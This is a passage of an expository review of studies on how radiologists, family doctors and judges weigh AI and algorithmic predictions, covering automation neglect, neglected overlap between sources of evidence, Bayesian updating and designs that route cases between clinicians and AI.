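The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of specialists. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors mostly order it for patients they already suspect of having the condition. Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai therefore assessed every patient with the full history, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. By this standard, the two findings were present in about 15% of cases.

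### An accurate AI that did not help on average

The AI and the radiologists can be compared by how often each gives a higher probability to a random case with the finding than to a random case without it. Guessing would succeed half the time. The AI succeeded 85% of the time and outperformed 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own reached 88%, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

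The 78% figure depends on the standard used to judge accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the specialists with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat fewer than half of the radiologists. When they kept only the cases where the specialists' average was clearly above or below 50%, it beat 61%. A standard based on the participants' own opinions favours radiologists who judge as the other participants do, so these lower figures do not refute the 78% figure, but they make the AI's lead look less secure.

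Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by nearly a fifth, but it did not improve their accuracy. With only the X-ray, their stated probabilities were on average 22.6 percentage points from the right answer, counting a finding as 100% if present and 0% if absent. Adding the AI's predictions raised this error by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, while adding the clinical history lowered it by 0.9 points. Offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no clear difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

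The average combines effects in opposite directions. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the scale. Too few cases had predictions above 80% to say much about that range. Seeing the prediction also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been uncertain and reduced it among those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

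Agarwal and colleagues argue that this harm rules out Bayesian updating with correct beliefs. Someone who follows Bayes' rule and knows how reliable the AI is will change a decision only if doing so reduces the expected harm, and can disregard a prediction that tells them nothing useful. They should therefore do at least as well with the AI as without it, whatever probability it gives. The radiologists did worse at some probabilities, so they either combined the evidence incorrectly or were wrong about how reliable the AI was.

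This argument has a gap, because the average distance from the right answer is not the same as expected harm. Suppose a radiologist would say 10% without the AI, and the AI's evidence correctly raises this to 30%, meaning that three in ten such patients have the finding. If the radiologist says 30%, the expected error is 42 points (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30). If they stick with 10%, it is 34 points (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10). A radiologist who updates perfectly on the AI's evidence can therefore score worse on this measure than one who ignores it. Counting wrong follow-up decisions has a similar problem, because a radiologist who thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm will accept more total errors to avoid misses.

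The researchers simulated how a Bayesian radiologist would have judged the same cases, and the simulated radiologist improved even where the real ones got worse. The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian, because it also corrects the radiologists' general tendency to state probabilities that are too high (they averaged 23%, for findings present in about 15% of cases). But the pattern of help and harm remained when the researchers first recalibrated each radiologist's answers.

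### How much weight the AI received

To estimate the weights in Grether's formula, the researchers needed each radiologist's probability for the same patient with and without the AI. Only the 68 radiologists who read the same patient's X-rays more than once could provide both.

They also had to estimate the strength of the AI's evidence from the data. If 15% of all patients have a finding, but 40% of those with a particular AI prediction have it, that prediction raises the odds from 3:17 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of about 3.8. This ratio measures how informative the prediction is to someone who knows only the base rate. A radiologist who has already looked at the X-ray may learn less from the prediction. The researchers therefore trained a second model to estimate how much the AI's prediction adds to what a particular radiologist has already reported.

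They then tested which of these two measures better explained how the radiologists changed their minds. The value of the AI's evidence on its own fitted far better than the value it added. The radiologists behaved as if all of the AI's evidence was new, although it came from the same image they were looking at, a pattern called signal dependence neglect. In the best-fitting model, the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.26 and the radiologist's own information 0.88, which is automation neglect.

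Suppose a radiologist's own estimate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The correct probability is 50%, but with the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at about 30%. This difference would often change the decision. Agarwal and colleagues inferred from radiologists' follow-up recommendations that the median radiologist considers a false alarm about half as bad as a miss, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability is above about one-third. A radiologist with that threshold would not recommend follow-up at 30%, even though the correct probability warrants it.

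The 0.26 is less certain than its standard error (0.02) suggests, because it depends on treating the reported probabilities as beliefs. Radiologists might combine the evidence perfectly but use the slider cautiously, reporting only 60% of their true log odds. If they were equally cautious with and without the AI, the estimated weight on their own information would be 1. But the researchers measured the AI's evidence from actual frequencies, so its estimated weight would be 0.6. This would look like automation neglect even though the radiologists treated both sources equally.

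Agarwal and colleagues removed this problem by converting the radiologists' unaided reports into actual frequencies. The weights then became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own information, which is closer to general conservatism than to neglect of the AI in particular. Cautious use of the slider cannot fully explain the original result, because it would not produce a weight as low as 0.26. Still, the size of the automation neglect depends heavily on whether the reports are converted. The finding of signal dependence neglect holds either way, because the model that ignores overlap fitted best in both versions.

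### Why neglected overlap does harm

Underweighting the AI wastes some of its evidence but does not make decisions worse than they would be without it. The radiologist at 20%, with a threshold of one-third, needs the odds to double from 1:4 to 1:2 before recommending follow-up. A Bayesian would recommend it if the AI's likelihood ratio were above 2. Someone who gives the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own information full weight would wait for a ratio above 14. If the ratio is between 2 and 14, they mistakenly don't recommend follow-up, just as they would have without the AI. If it is above 14, both recommend follow-up. This person therefore never recommends follow-up because of the AI when a Bayesian would not.

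This guarantee holds only if radiologists give their own information a weight of exactly 1. A weight of 0.88 pulls every estimate slightly towards 50%, so a radiologist whose estimate is 32% would move to 34% after an uninformative AI prediction and cross the threshold. But only estimates between about 31% and 33% would cross it this way, so this cannot explain much of the harm.

Ignoring the overlap between the radiologist's evidence and the AI's can do more damage. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 25% probability of the finding. Among patients who receive the AI's prediction, 40% have the finding, so the prediction's likelihood ratio on its own is 3.8. But the AI has reacted to the same shadow and adds no new information, so the correct probability is still 25%, and the radiologist should not recommend follow-up. If they treat the AI's evidence as independent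 and use the estimated weights, they reach 35% and wrongly recommend follow-up, which they would not have done without the AI.

Automation neglect limits the error in this example. A radiologist who ignored the overlap but gave both sources full weight would reach 56%. So training radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about overlap, could make some decisions worse. A display that exaggerates the AI's probabilities to make people respond to them, like the one Nizri and colleagues tested, could do the same.

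A radiologist who ignores the overlap between their evidence and the AI's can even adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, and a calibrated AI predicts 30% for one patient. On its own, that prediction is evidence for the finding. But if the radiologist sees what looks like a clear opacity and estimates 70%, the AI's 30% for the same image may be a reason for doubt. Ignoring the overlap would then lead them to raise their estimate when they should lower it.

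Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by how ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own would change the radiologist's estimate. They then compared the radiologists' actual errors with and without the AI.

| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no overshooting | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
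| Right direction, may overshoot | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
| Wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, these effects almost cancel out, which matches the average effect of roughly zero. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, the radiologists lowered their estimates on average. This conflicts with another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists report whichever is higher, their own probability or the AI's, perhaps because they fear being sued over a missed finding.

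Another possible explanation is that the AI's probabilities were too high. Among the 159 radiologists who saw each patient once, the AI's predictions averaged about 31%, roughly twice the frequency of the two findings. The comparison is rough because the average may include other findings. But if findings displayed at 40% were present only 20% of the time, radiologists who took the number literally would have overreacted even if their reasoning was perfect. Whether the problem is faulty reasoning or a miscalibrated display matters a great deal to a hospital, because recalibrating the display is much easier than teaching every radiologist to allow for overlap.

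It is also unclear how far the model applies to other professions. Neglected overlap also appears in Huang and colleagues' work with family doctors, but research on loan specialists has produced a competing model of updating.

### Who gains from the AI

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated separate weights for each of the 68 radiologists. The weights differ between radiologists, even after a statistical correction that pulls noisy individual estimates towards the average. Radiologists shown the same AI probability will therefore weigh it differently.

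Across the whole experiment, 48% of radiologists were more accurate on the two main findings with the AI than without it. This figure doesn't show on its own that the AI affected radiologists differently, because about half would appear to improve by chance even if the AI had no effect on anyone.

A separate 2024 analysis of 140 of the radiologists, by the same four researchers and two co-authors, provides better evidence. It covered 15 findings and corrected for noise. With the AI, average error fell by about 0.5 points on a 100-point scale for the half of radiologists who benefited more, and rose by about 0.4 points for the other half. These effects are modest, since radiologists' errors without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, but chance alone does not explain them.

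The analysis did not find a good way to predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI. Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without the AI all failed to do so. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases without the AI will probably do better next time, whatever help they get, and this can look like a benefit of the AI. The researchers therefore measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. When they used the same patients for both, they found a strong but spurious relationship in which weaker radiologists gained more.

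Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data from all 227 radiologists and added a measure of how well they know their own accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of five points. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with smaller gaps gained more from the AI. An improvement of one standard deviation on this measure was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points in accuracy, nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points.

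Radiologists' knowledge of their own accuracy did not predict how much they gained from the AI when Martin considered it alone. It did so only after controlling for accuracy, because more accurate radiologists also tend to know their own accuracy better (the published coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7). Accurate radiologists have less room to improve, but knowing one's own accuracy seems to help people use the AI, so the two tendencies cancel out unless the analysis separates them. With both in the model, less accurate radiologists gained significantly more, which qualifies the earlier conclusion that unaided accuracy predicts little.

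The result is plausible, since people who know how often they are wrong should be better at judging when to defer. But the evidence is fairly weak. The relationship was not statistically significant among 140 radiologists chosen to approximate the earlier sample, or when Martin used a more standard measure of calibration. The analysis was not preregistered, and it shows only an association, so it doesn't establish what would happen if a hospital trained radiologists to judge their own accuracy better.

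The accuracy measure is also odd, because the 15 findings were absent roughly 94% of the time. Someone who always answered "absent" would have beaten the average radiologist, who was right 90% of the time. Some of the less accurate radiologists may have reported too many findings, and the AI's low predictions may have led them to report fewer.

For now, a hospital that wants to know which of its radiologists benefit from an AI probably has to test them with it.

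### Sending each case to the radiologist or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues instead propose withholding the AI's predictions from radiologists in most cases. The AI reads every X-ray first. Depending on its prediction, the system then accepts the AI's answer, sends the case to a radiologist who does not see the prediction, or sends it to a radiologist who does.

The researchers looked for the rule for dividing cases between radiologists and the AI that had the lowest total cost, counting the harm from wrong decisions and about $10 of a radiologist's time per patient. They did not know what a missed diagnosis costs, so they repeated the calculation for values from $1 to $100,000. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without the AI.

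The earlier results imply that a radiologist with the AI is the best choice in few cases. When the AI gives a finding a very low probability, its predictions help radiologists, but the AI alone does better. When the AI gives an intermediate probability, radiologists do better than the AI, and seeing its prediction makes them do worse. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best rule for assigning cases would give many more to a radiologist with the AI.

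By this calculation, the most accurate rule would make fewer costly errors than radiologists alone and save $4.90 of their time per patient. These gains could be smaller in practice. The calculation treats one finding at a time, but an X-ray can show many, and a radiologist who has to look at the image for another reason saves no time. Radiologists would also soon learn that the system sends them the cases on which the AI was uncertain, so they would know roughly what it had predicted without seeing the number, and might react to that.

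Alternatively, the radiologist could state a probability without seeing the AI's, and software could combine the two, much as Edwards recommended for military warning systems. The 88% success rate of the statistical combination suggests that this could work better than either source alone. However, Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might adjust their answers in response. A radiologist who believes the probability is 60% but expects the software to lower it may report 90%, and the software's estimate of how informative radiologists' answers are would no longer hold.

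### AI for pulmonary embolism in real practice

An experiment lasting a few sessions cannot show how radiologists treat an AI after years of working with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines a commercial AI tool that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A large American academic health system introduced the tool at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The study covers about 117,000 scans from before and after the introduction, read by 389 radiologists.

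This AI either flags a clot or does not, without displaying a probability. A flag moves the scan to the top of the queue and brings up an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. The records contain the flag and the radiologist's diagnosis but not the radiologist's belief, so they cannot provide weights like those from the X-ray experiment.

Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. Because clots are uncommon, even a perfect radiologist would agree more often with the AI's negative results than with its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, however, take the difference to mean that radiologists accept negative results more readily.

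Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the AI catches 88% of clots and correctly clears 86% of the other patients. The study cites these pooled accuracy figures for AI systems of this kind. The AI would correctly flag 88 patients and wrongly flag 126, and it would correctly clear 774 and wrongly clear 12. A radiologist who was always right would agree with more than 98% of the negative results but only 41% of the flags. The system in the study flagged only about 11% of scans, so it must raise far fewer false alarms than this, but a radiologist who was always right could still reject a larger share of its flags than of its negative results. Radiologists in the study rejected a flag in 1.7% of all scans and diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged in a similar share, 1.6%.

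Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed roughly level. They rarely disagreed with its negative results throughout this period.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations. Radiologists may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right. They may have stopped checking them as carefully (automation bias). Or the hospital's incentives may have favoured agreement, since a radiologist who wrongly overrules a flag has to explain why they missed a clot despite a recorded warning. These explanations have very different implications for patients, but each would lead to fewer rejections.

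The flags may also have become more accurate, or the mix of patients and radiologists may have changed. The share of scans on which radiologists diagnose a clot offers a partial check. It should have risen by about two percentage points, from about 10%, if radiologists simply accepted more of the same flags, but it need not have risen if the flags improved. The study reports no visible change, but the share varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, so a two-point rise would be easy to miss. The researchers say the system's core functions stayed the same while its integration with the reading software improved.

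To judge whether radiologists were right to become more accepting, it would help most to know whether the flags they rejected were real clots. Some patients with a rejected flag had another scan within 30 days. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. These percentages appear to rest on only 26 patients, who are unlikely to be typical because most patients never had a second scan. A new clot could also have formed between scans. The follow-up scans therefore cannot settle the question.

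The radiologists also differed in how often they rejected the AI's flags. In the first year, the 5% who disagreed most rejected about 65% or more of them. That figure fell to 30% by the second year but rose again to about 50% by the fifth, while the median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero.

Chance probably accounts for a good part of this spread. The median radiologist in the study read about five of these scans a month and would see about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting any given flag, about one in eleven would still reject at least three of seven. The extremes are therefore weak evidence of how many radiologists habitually distrust the AI. Correcting for noise, as the X-ray study did, would give a better estimate.

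Years of experience did not predict agreement with the flags, just as they did not predict who gained from the AI in the X-ray experiment. Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18%, but this was one of many comparisons, which makes the difference less convincing. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts to inspect them agreed with 91% of the flags. Those who inspected very few and those who inspected nearly half both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who inspected very few ignored the AI, while those who inspected nearly half scrutinized it and found reasons to disagree. If so, a hospital that monitored only how often its radiologists overruled the AI could not tell these two groups apart.

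## Family doctors given an AI result or a dipstick result

We cannot tell from the X-ray experiment whether the radiologists discounted the AI because it was an AI or because they would discount any outside opinion. Huang and colleagues separated these possibilities by giving family doctors the same evidence under two labels.

### The same accuracy under two labels

In late 2025, 372 doctors from about a fifth of Denmark's primary care clinics read descriptions of women aged 22 to 35 who might have a urinary tract infection. Doctors have to make an educated guess in such cases, because a laboratory culture takes two to four days and antibiotics help only if the infection is bacterial. For each of six patients, the doctors estimated the probability of infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative test result and answered both questions again.

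For 193 randomly chosen doctors, the result came from a dipstick, a strip that detects signs of white blood cells in urine. For the other 179, it came from an imaginary AI tool that predicts the laboratory culture result from the patient's medical records and dipstick result. The AI gave only a positive or negative answer, without a probability. Both groups read that their test had a sensitivity of 80% (it is positive for 80% of infected patients) and a specificity of 60% (it is negative for 60% of uninfected patients). Huang and colleagues based these figures on the real dipstick, whose measured values are 81% and 58%.

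A doctor who applies Bayes' rule to the stated accuracy should respond the same way to either result. Any average difference between the groups therefore comes from the source, and the researchers do not need to know whether the imaginary patients were infected. The doctors' experience with dipsticks also gave them no reason to favour the dipstick, because before reading the stated figures they estimated its sensitivity at about 76% and its specificity at about 50%, on average.

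The evidence under the two labels was not quite identical, however. The AI used the patient's history, a little of which the doctor had already read in the description, so a strict Bayesian would give the AI result slightly less weight. This overlap is unlikely to explain much, because the descriptions contained little history and a later part of the experiment showed that these doctors did not discount overlapping evidence even when an on-screen message pointed it out.

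### Doctors who ignored the AI

The dipstick result moved the doctors' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI result moved them by 7.6 points (41%) less.

Much of this gap comes from doctors who barely responded to the AI. In the AI group, 34% changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. If we assume that these doctors in both groups did not move at all, the others moved by 16 or 17 points with the AI, nearly as much as the 20 or so points with the dipstick.

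Huang and colleagues linked the doctors' clinics to national health records to see what distinguished the 61 doctors who ignored the AI. Their clinics were more likely to rely heavily on telephone consultations, which are old-fashioned in Denmark, and less likely to make heavy use of microscopes for diagnosis. Weaker evidence suggested that these clinics also held fewer consultations by email and video. The doctors who ignored the AI did not differ clearly from the others in age, sex, familiarity with generative AI, antibiotic prescribing, or how often their clinics' patients were admitted to hospital with an avoidable urinary infection.

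These comparisons are fairly weak evidence. The researchers tested 25 characteristics, and the two clearest results (both p = 0.009) would not be significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The records also describe clinics, which have more than three doctors on average, rather than individual doctors. With only 61 doctors in the smaller group, a characteristic could change the chance of ignoring the AI by ten percentage points without the comparisons detecting it. Still, nothing in the records suggests that mainly the worse doctors ignored the AI, so a health service could not easily use its usual quality measures to identify the doctors who did.

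The doctors' own comments are more informative. Those who used the AI's result tended to mention its accuracy or that it drew on more data than they had. Those who ignored it more often said they distrusted it or could not see how it worked. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet". Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because malpractice suits are almost unknown in Denmark. The doctors commented after judging the six cases, so some may have been justifying their decisions.

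A doctor who distrusts the AI in this way may still be reasoning well from that belief. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds automation neglect, in an experiment where the AI gave recommendations in words instead of numbers. Its estimates suggest that people gave the AI more weight the more accurate they believed it to be. The Danish doctors had read how accurate the AI was and had been told to assume that it was clinically approved, but some evidently did not accept this.

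### Negative results from the AI

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one. A positive result is twice as common among infected patients as among uninfected ones (80% against 40%), so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is three times as common among uninfected patients (60% against 20%), so it divides the odds by three. A doctor who starts with a 50% estimate of infection should go up to 67% after a positive result and down to 25% after a negative one. If the doctor treats the negative result as no stronger than the positive one, they will only go down to 33%.

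Huang and colleagues used a version of Grether's formula to estimate separate weights for positive and negative results. The table converts those weights into the probability a doctor would reach after starting at 50%.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick, all doctors | 68% | 23% |
| AI, all doctors | 65% | 35% |
| AI, without the doctors who ignored it | 71% | 30% |

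With the dipstick, the doctors followed Bayes' rule closely and if anything overreacted slightly, with weights of 1.07 for positive results and 1.12 for negative ones. With the AI, the weights were 0.87 for positive results and only 0.55 for negative ones. When the doctors who ignored the AI are excluded, these weights rise to 1.26 and 0.77, which means the remaining doctors overreacted to positive AI results and underreacted to negative ones.

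Those remaining doctors moved almost equally far in both directions on the log-odds scale, multiplying or dividing the odds by about 2.4. A test that is right 70% of the time for both infected and uninfected patients would change the odds by a factor of 2.3. Perhaps some of the doctors averaged 80% and 60% and thought of the AI as "70% accurate". That would be an easy mistake to make with an unfamiliar tool, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

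Huang and colleagues attribute the difference in how doctors responded to the AI and the dipstick to training. Medical students learn that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules a disease out, and Danish doctors learn this rule for the dipstick in particular. They have no such rule for a new AI, and they did not work one out from the two percentages.

Augenblick and colleagues used playing cards to measure people's tendency to overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence. That tendency fits the doctors' results much less well. The curve from the card study predicts weights of about 0.96 for a result that doubles the odds and 0.86 for one that divides them by three. This gap is much smaller than the one doctors showed with the AI, and the curve predicts the same gap for the dipstick, where doctors showed none.

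Caution is harder to rule out. A doctor who fears missing an infection might deliberately discount a negative result from an unfamiliar source. Huang and colleagues reply that such a doctor should adjust their estimate less after a negative result than after a positive one, whereas the doctors adjusted theirs equally far after both. But the negative result was the stronger evidence, so a cautious doctor who discounted it could still end up responding about equally to both. An AI with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80% would better distinguish the two explanations, because its positive results would be the stronger evidence. Doctors who treat both results as equally strong would then underreact to the positive ones, while cautious doctors would still underreact to the negative ones.

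Unlike the 41% gap, the difference in the weight doctors gave to positive and negative results was not a registered hypothesis. *AI adoption in primary care* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2025), the plan the researchers registered before the survey opened, contained the hypotheses that doctors would respond differently to the AI than to the dipstick, and differently to overlapping results than to independent ones. It mentioned positive and negative results only under further analyses, with no prediction about which would receive less weight. The difference between positive and negative results is several times its margin of error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but it would be good to see it repeated with another AI and another disease.

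The doctors' weak response to negative AI results also affected their prescribing. Among doctors who intended to prescribe antibiotics and then saw a negative result, about 40% changed their minds if it came from the dipstick, but only about 25% if it came from the AI. Across all cases with a negative result, doctors prescribed antibiotics 31% more often with the AI, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Positive results led to similar prescribing in both groups. Some of the extra prescriptions might have been right for a real patient, but unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria. An AI used in this way would add more to that problem than an equally accurate dipstick.

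### Counting the dipstick twice

The doctors then judged three more patients, all with mild symptoms, and saw both an AI result and a dipstick result. The two results always agreed. Half of the doctors read that the AI had already used the dipstick result in its prediction, and a reminder appeared under the dipstick result for every patient. The other half read that the AI had not used it.

Suppose a doctor thinks the probability of infection is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A positive dipstick would double these odds. A positive result from an AI with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, as it had for doctors who started the survey with the dipstick, would triple them. If both are positive and the results are independent, the odds rise to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. If the AI has already made full use of the dipstick, only the AI's result counts, and the probability is 43%.

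By Bayes' rule, doctors who knew the results overlapped should have moved their estimates by 7.3 points less on average than those who knew the results were independent. They moved them by only 0.2 points less, and the margin of error excludes a reduction of more than about three points. This is signal dependence neglect, the error Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists. Here the researchers controlled what the doctors read about the overlap, so they did not have to estimate it from the data.

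Fewer than 30% of the doctors said they believed they could get more information from the dipstick than the AI had. Excluding them did not change the result, and neither did excluding the doctors who had ignored the AI earlier.

After two positive results, the doctors gave the evidence a weight of 1.28 if it overlapped and 0.76 if it was independent. They made much the same adjustment either way, which was too large for overlapping evidence and too small for independent evidence. After two overlapping negative results, the weight was 0.91, close to correct. Reluctance to accept a negative AI result and failure to allow for overlap have opposite effects, so here they may have largely cancelled out. Correcting only one of these errors could make a doctor's estimate worse.

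Huang and colleagues also compared the same doctors' prescriptions for patients with identical mild symptoms. The doctors prescribed antibiotics in 8% of cases when they saw only a positive AI result, and in about 16% when they also saw a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used. The comparison is based on 130 cases, and every doctor saw the AI result alone first. In that first part of the survey, the patients with mild symptoms appeared among patients in severe pain, while in the last part every patient had mild symptoms. Mild cases may therefore have seemed less in need of treatment in the first part, so the near doubling may exaggerate the effect of the redundant dipstick.

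### Training, or one combined result

Huang and colleagues discuss several remedies but tested none. One is to train doctors to interpret the AI as they were once taught to interpret the dipstick. The doctors' good use of the dipstick suggests this is possible, but they had both a rule and years of practice with it. A reminder on every screen was not enough to make them allow for overlap.

Another option is for the AI to combine all the test results and show the doctor only its conclusion, so that the doctor could not count the dipstick twice. But more than 75% of the doctors thought it important to see the dipstick result separately, and hiding it would make it harder for them to notice when the AI was wrong. It would also conflict with efforts to make medical AI more transparent. Alternatively, developers could build an AI that uses only information the doctor does not have. This would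 avoid the overlap and leave the doctor to combine the AI's result with the other information.

For AI that gives a yes-or-no answer, Huang and colleagues also suggest choosing the cutoff with human errors in mind. A higher cutoff would produce fewer positive results, lowering sensitivity and raising specificity until the two were equal. Doctors who see positive and negative results as equally strong evidence would then be right. But the AI would miss more infections, which the low cutoff was meant to prevent. Whether the higher cutoff is worthwhile depends on how many of those infections doctors would treat anyway.

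### Predicting a doctor's response to AI from other measurements

A health service that measured its doctors' reasoning with the dipstick would conclude that they needed no help. It would predict that a negative AI result would lower a doctor's estimate from 50% to about 23%, but the actual average was 35%. The same doctors can be nearly Bayesian with a familiar test and conservative with an AI, though the experiment shows this only for averages, because no doctor judged the first six patients with both sources. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but it does not show which doctors would have responded differently to a different label.

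A correction based on the AI group's average would not work well either. Changing the strength of the displayed evidence will not help a doctor who gives it no weight, and the doctors who did use the AI already overreacted to its positive results.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to AI itself. The dipstick is a real product that the doctors have used for years, whereas the AI existed only in the survey. An unfamiliar blood test with the same stated accuracy might have had the same effect. If, as Huang and colleagues propose, the error with negative results came from the lack of a learned rule, the blood test would have produced at least that error. Giving a third group of doctors results from such a test would show whether it does. If novelty is the main cause, the distortion should shrink with use, as rejections of the AI's flags did among the radiologists reading scans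 for blood clots. The Danish doctors received no feedback on their answers, so they had no chance to learn.

The doctors' survey answers were loosely related to real practice. The quarter of doctors who prescribed most readily in the survey worked in clinics that prescribed more antibiotics to similar patients than the clinics of the quarter who prescribed least readily. The clinics of the middle two quarters did not differ clearly from those of the lowest.

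*To test or not to test?* measured how 939 French general practitioners weight probabilities, using their answers to questions about risky choices. Most showed the usual inverse-S weighting. The researchers separated this weighting from how the doctors valued outcomes, and found that doctors who were more risk-averse in their valuation of outcomes ordered more laboratory tests.

Such questions can also use outcomes other than money. Attema, He and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased assessment of disease surveillance utilities*, asked 69 public and animal health professionals to choose between ways of improving rabies surveillance. One option might have a 25% chance of detecting exposures ten days sooner and otherwise detect them two days sooner, while the other offered a certain improvement between those two. The participants showed considerable probability weighting for both improvements and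 deteriorations. They were unpaid volunteers, but the choices were much closer to their work than a lottery would be.

Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou (2018), in *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'*, surveyed 1,568 French general practitioners, who described themselves as more willing to take risks with their own health than with their patients'. These self-ratings cannot show whether doctors also weight probabilities differently for patients, but they are a reason to be careful about applying a probability-weighting curve estimated from doctors' personal gambles to their decisions about patients.

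No published study appears to have measured doctors' weighting functions and then observed how the same doctors use an AI. Huang and colleagues did ask doctors to rate their general willingness to take risks, and the gap between the AI and the dipstick stayed at nearly seven points after they adjusted for those ratings. A weighting function could not easily explain that gap anyway, because the gap is in stated beliefs, but it could help explain differences in prescribing.

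## Judges and other reviewers given risk scores

The Danish doctors stated a probability before and after each result, so the researchers could see what they believed. A court file usually contains a score, a decision and perhaps a written reason, so researchers have to infer the judge's belief from the decision. Two detailed studies of this kind examine American courts that used simple scoring systems, with data from the early 2000s and from 2016 to 2020. These systems add up points for things like age and criminal record, so the studies are a poor guide to how judges would treat a current AI system, but a judge's decision to override the score is equally hard to interpret in either case.

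### One override, four explanations

Suppose a bail judge receives a score that means the defendant has a 10% chance of missing a court date or being arrested again. The court's policy is to detain only people whose risk is above 15%, but the judge detains this defendant.

| Explanation | What the judge believes | Why the judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted probability | 10% | Weights the risk along Tversky and Kahneman's curve, so that 10% counts like 17% |
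| Different view of error costs | 10% | Thinks a missed offence is ten times as bad as a needless detention, which puts the threshold at 9% |
| Private information | 18% | Has read something in the file that doubles the odds |
| Distrust | 20% | Ignores the score and relies on a personal estimate |

Asking the judge for a probability before and after showing the score would help distinguish these explanations. A judge who distrusts the score would say 20% both times, while one with private information would adjust toward the score but stay above it. The court could test whether that information was useful by checking what happened to defendants released by other judges who had the same score and the same detail in their files. If 18% of them offended, the judge was right to go above the score. Distorted weighting and a different view of error costs both leave the stated belief at 10%, so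 distinguishing them requires changing the stakes, as with the benefits officials.

### Virginia judges and the low-risk box

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who faced jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. If a defendant scored below a cutoff meant to identify the least risky quarter, a ticked box on the cover page recommended an alternative such as probation. Judges could look up the score itself, but it didn't come with an estimated probability of reoffending.

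In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared otherwise similar defendants just above and just below the cutoff. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they followed it in only 44% of the cases where it appeared. Overall, using the score did not change incarceration rates for these offences, and the researchers found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending.

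The clearest pattern in the exceptions was leniency towards the young. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison. Youth raises the risk score, however. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier periods of adult incarceration add nine. In a simulation of full compliance, young defendants' incarceration rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but the actual rise was four. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges were pursuing another aim, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. In the published version (2024), they call the deviations "suggestive of alternative objectives".

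Probability weighting cannot explain this pattern, because it would distort a given score in the same way whatever the defendant's age. A mistaken belief about age and reoffending might explain it. Since youth itself adds points, a young defendant will tend to have a shorter criminal record than an older one with the same score. A judge who looked at the record and did not realize that young people reoffend more often would underestimate the young defendant's risk, and the resulting leniency would look like mercy. Comparing people with the same guideline sentence reduces this problem, because the guidelines take criminal record into account, but it may not remove it.

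To test whether judges were using information the score lacked, the researchers built a second prediction model from a wider set of court data. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), young defendants still received sentences about 23% shorter after the analysis controlled for this model's predictions. But the model was hardly better than the official score. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the official score rated the reoffender as higher risk 58% of the time and the new model 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The new model is therefore too weak to rule out that judges noticed something it missed. Judges also had some reason to distrust the official score, given its low accuracy.

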